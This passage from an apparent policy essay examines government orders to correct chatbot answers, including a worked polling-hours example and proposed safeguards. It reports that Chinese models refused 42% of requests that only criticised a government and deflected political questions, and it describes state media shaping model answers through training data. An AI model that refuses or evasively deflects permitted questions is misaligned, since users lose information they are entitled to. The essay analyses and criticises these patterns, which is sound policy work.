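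The Chinese models often refused requests for help with organising, but they also refused 42% of requests that only expressed criticism of a government. Yet when the researchers asked them to classify requests instead of helping, three of the four correctly labelled this kind of criticism as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a company has reason to refuse too much if regulators punish it for permitting banned content but not for blocking acceptable content. Frequent correction orders could create the same incentive.

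Such restrictions are also hard to observe. Researchers can count deleted posts, but only the user sees a refusal. The models also deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese, compared with 2% in English, for example by recommending official channels or giving heavily qualified replies. An auditor who counted only open refusals would miss these. Liu and colleagues detected the pattern without help from the companies, however, so a change of this size is difficult to hide from systematic testing, although a small change to one answer would be much easier to hide.

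The experiment does not show that Chinese regulation caused the refusals. The four American models also refused 22.9% of the requests about China and none of those about a foreign democracy, so part of the difference must have another cause. But other evidence suggests a link with regulation. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 political questions to Chinese and other models. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter and less accurate answers, and the gap narrowed on less sensitive questions. CEIAS, a think tank that studies Asia, puts the Chinese models' refusal rates at 30% to 60%, compared with 0% to 3% for Western models.

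Ball and Hackemann describe how regulation might produce this result. China's regulator reportedly has companies prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. This example supports the objection most strongly when a correction power covers political claims and companies are expected to change their models. It is much less relevant to a power used for notices about polling hours.

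Governments can also influence answers without giving orders. Fortune (2026) reports on research into how Chinese state media reach the training data of Western models, although the research doesn't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated them. State media can influence answers through search too. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) tested how models answer questions about territorial disputes using articles from state media. Articles aimed at foreign audiences particularly increased the differences between answers in different languages. A public register of correction orders would not reveal either kind of influence.

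### Safeguards against hidden control

The most effective safeguard is probably to limit the power to a narrow subject, which could be voting logistics, meaning dates, hours, polling places, identification and deadlines. These have official answers that anyone can look up, and a company can supply them without changing what its chatbot writes about parties or ministers. The statute should contain a closed list of subjects, because an open-ended list like POFMA's list of public interests would let a minister extend the power to other subjects.

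A closed list doesn't resolve the case where officials shut a polling station early and a chatbot accurately reports it. The law could require the chatbot to give the published hours but let it add that a particular station has reportedly closed.

Visible notices address the concern that users won't know about a change. A notice might read "Correction required by law: polling stations close at 8 p.m.", with a link to the official source. It should stay as long as the requirement lasts, even when the chatbot's own answer is correct. If the company replaces a wrong answer, it could keep the old text behind a link so that readers can compare the two versions, as they can with a corrected post.

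Publishing the orders would let journalists and researchers look for patterns, such as orders that protect only one party. Each entry in the register should include sample answers from before and after the change. Officials might make private requests instead, so companies should have to publish those as well. Ball and Hackemann report that the Trump administration has pressed American companies to change their models, for example by removing instructions about diversity. A company under such pressure may not want to disclose it, so outside tests are also necessary. Ball and Hackemann also recommend competition between models. If one chatbot suddenly avoids a subject, users can compare it with others, but this won't help if the same order applies to them all.

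An order about polling hours should expire when the polls close. The company can then delete an instruction it added to the chatbot, but it can't reliably reverse a change it trained into the model. Such a change may also affect users abroad and, as Liu and colleagues observe, is included in every copy of the model that other people download. The law should therefore forbid orders that require retraining, even though the error could then return at the next election.

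Independent review would help most if it happened automatically. Unlike POFMA, a new law could make an order lapse after 24 hours unless a judge or an independent election commission confirmed it. The reviewer could consider whether the correction was necessary, which Singapore's courts can't do on appeal.

The reviewer should also check that the company hasn't become too cautious. China's limit on refusals of permitted questions is a useful model. After an order about polling hours, testers could ask the chatbot about long queues, complaints against the election office and criticism of the government, and check that it still answers. The government shouldn't choose those questions, because it could leave out the ones it would prefer chatbots not to answer.

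These safeguards would be much less reassuring if the power covered claims about how ministers behave. A notice and a register can show that the government has intervened, but they can't provide an agreed answer to check the chatbot against.

### The polling-hours error, hour by hour

Suppose polling day is a Saturday, and the 200,000 questions arrive evenly between 8 a.m. and midnight from Monday to Friday. That makes 2,500 questions an hour. At an error rate of 2%, 50 voters an hour would read the false answer that polls close at 6 p.m. A fix that cut the error rate to 0.1% would reduce that to 2.5 voters an hour.

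Under the system-wide duties, the company has already loaded the official hours, but a fault stops them from reaching the model in some conversations, so both designs start with the same error rate. Under the duty to correct on notice, nobody reports the error until Friday.

| Time | Duty to correct on notice | System-wide duties |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | 50 wrong answers so far; nobody has noticed | 50 wrong answers so far; the company asks 500 test questions and gets about ten wrong answers |
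| Monday, 11 a.m. | 150 wrong answers | 150 wrong answers; the company repairs the fault and adds a notice |
| Monday, 2 p.m. | 300 wrong answers | The fix passes a test of 3,000 questions, and the company publishes a log entry |
| Monday, 6 p.m. | 500 wrong answers | The company messages about 85 of the 150 voters misinformed before the fix |
| Friday, noon | 3,400 wrong answers; an election official reports the error with a screenshot and a link to the official hours | About 310 wrong answers; the daily tests continue |
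| Friday, 1 p.m. | 3,450 wrong answers; the company adds the official time and a notice | No change |
| Friday, 4 p.m. | The fix passes a test of 3,000 questions | No change |
| Friday, 6 p.m. | The company messages about 1,970 of the 3,450 voters misinformed before the fix | No change |
| Friday, midnight | About 3,480 wrong answers in total | About 340 wrong answers in total |
| Saturday, 8 p.m. | Polls close, and the notice expires | Polls close, and the notice expires |

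As before, the numbers of voters contacted assume that the company can find and reach 57% of them. If nothing is done and a quarter of the 4,000 miss the election, 1,000 votes are lost. Under the earlier guesses about how many people see a message in time, believe it and can still vote, the duty to correct on notice saves about 310 of those votes. More than half of these are saved by the messages, because most of the wrong answers have already gone out by Friday. The system-wide duties save about 920, almost all by preventing wrong answers.

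An earlier report would narrow the gap. If the official had sent it at noon on Wednesday, the total would have been about 1,960 wrong answers instead of 3,480.

The example also assumes that Monday's test includes a question that produces the error. If the error affected only one district and no test question mentioned that district, the company would learn of the error only from a report, and of the two duties, only the duty to correct on notice would help.
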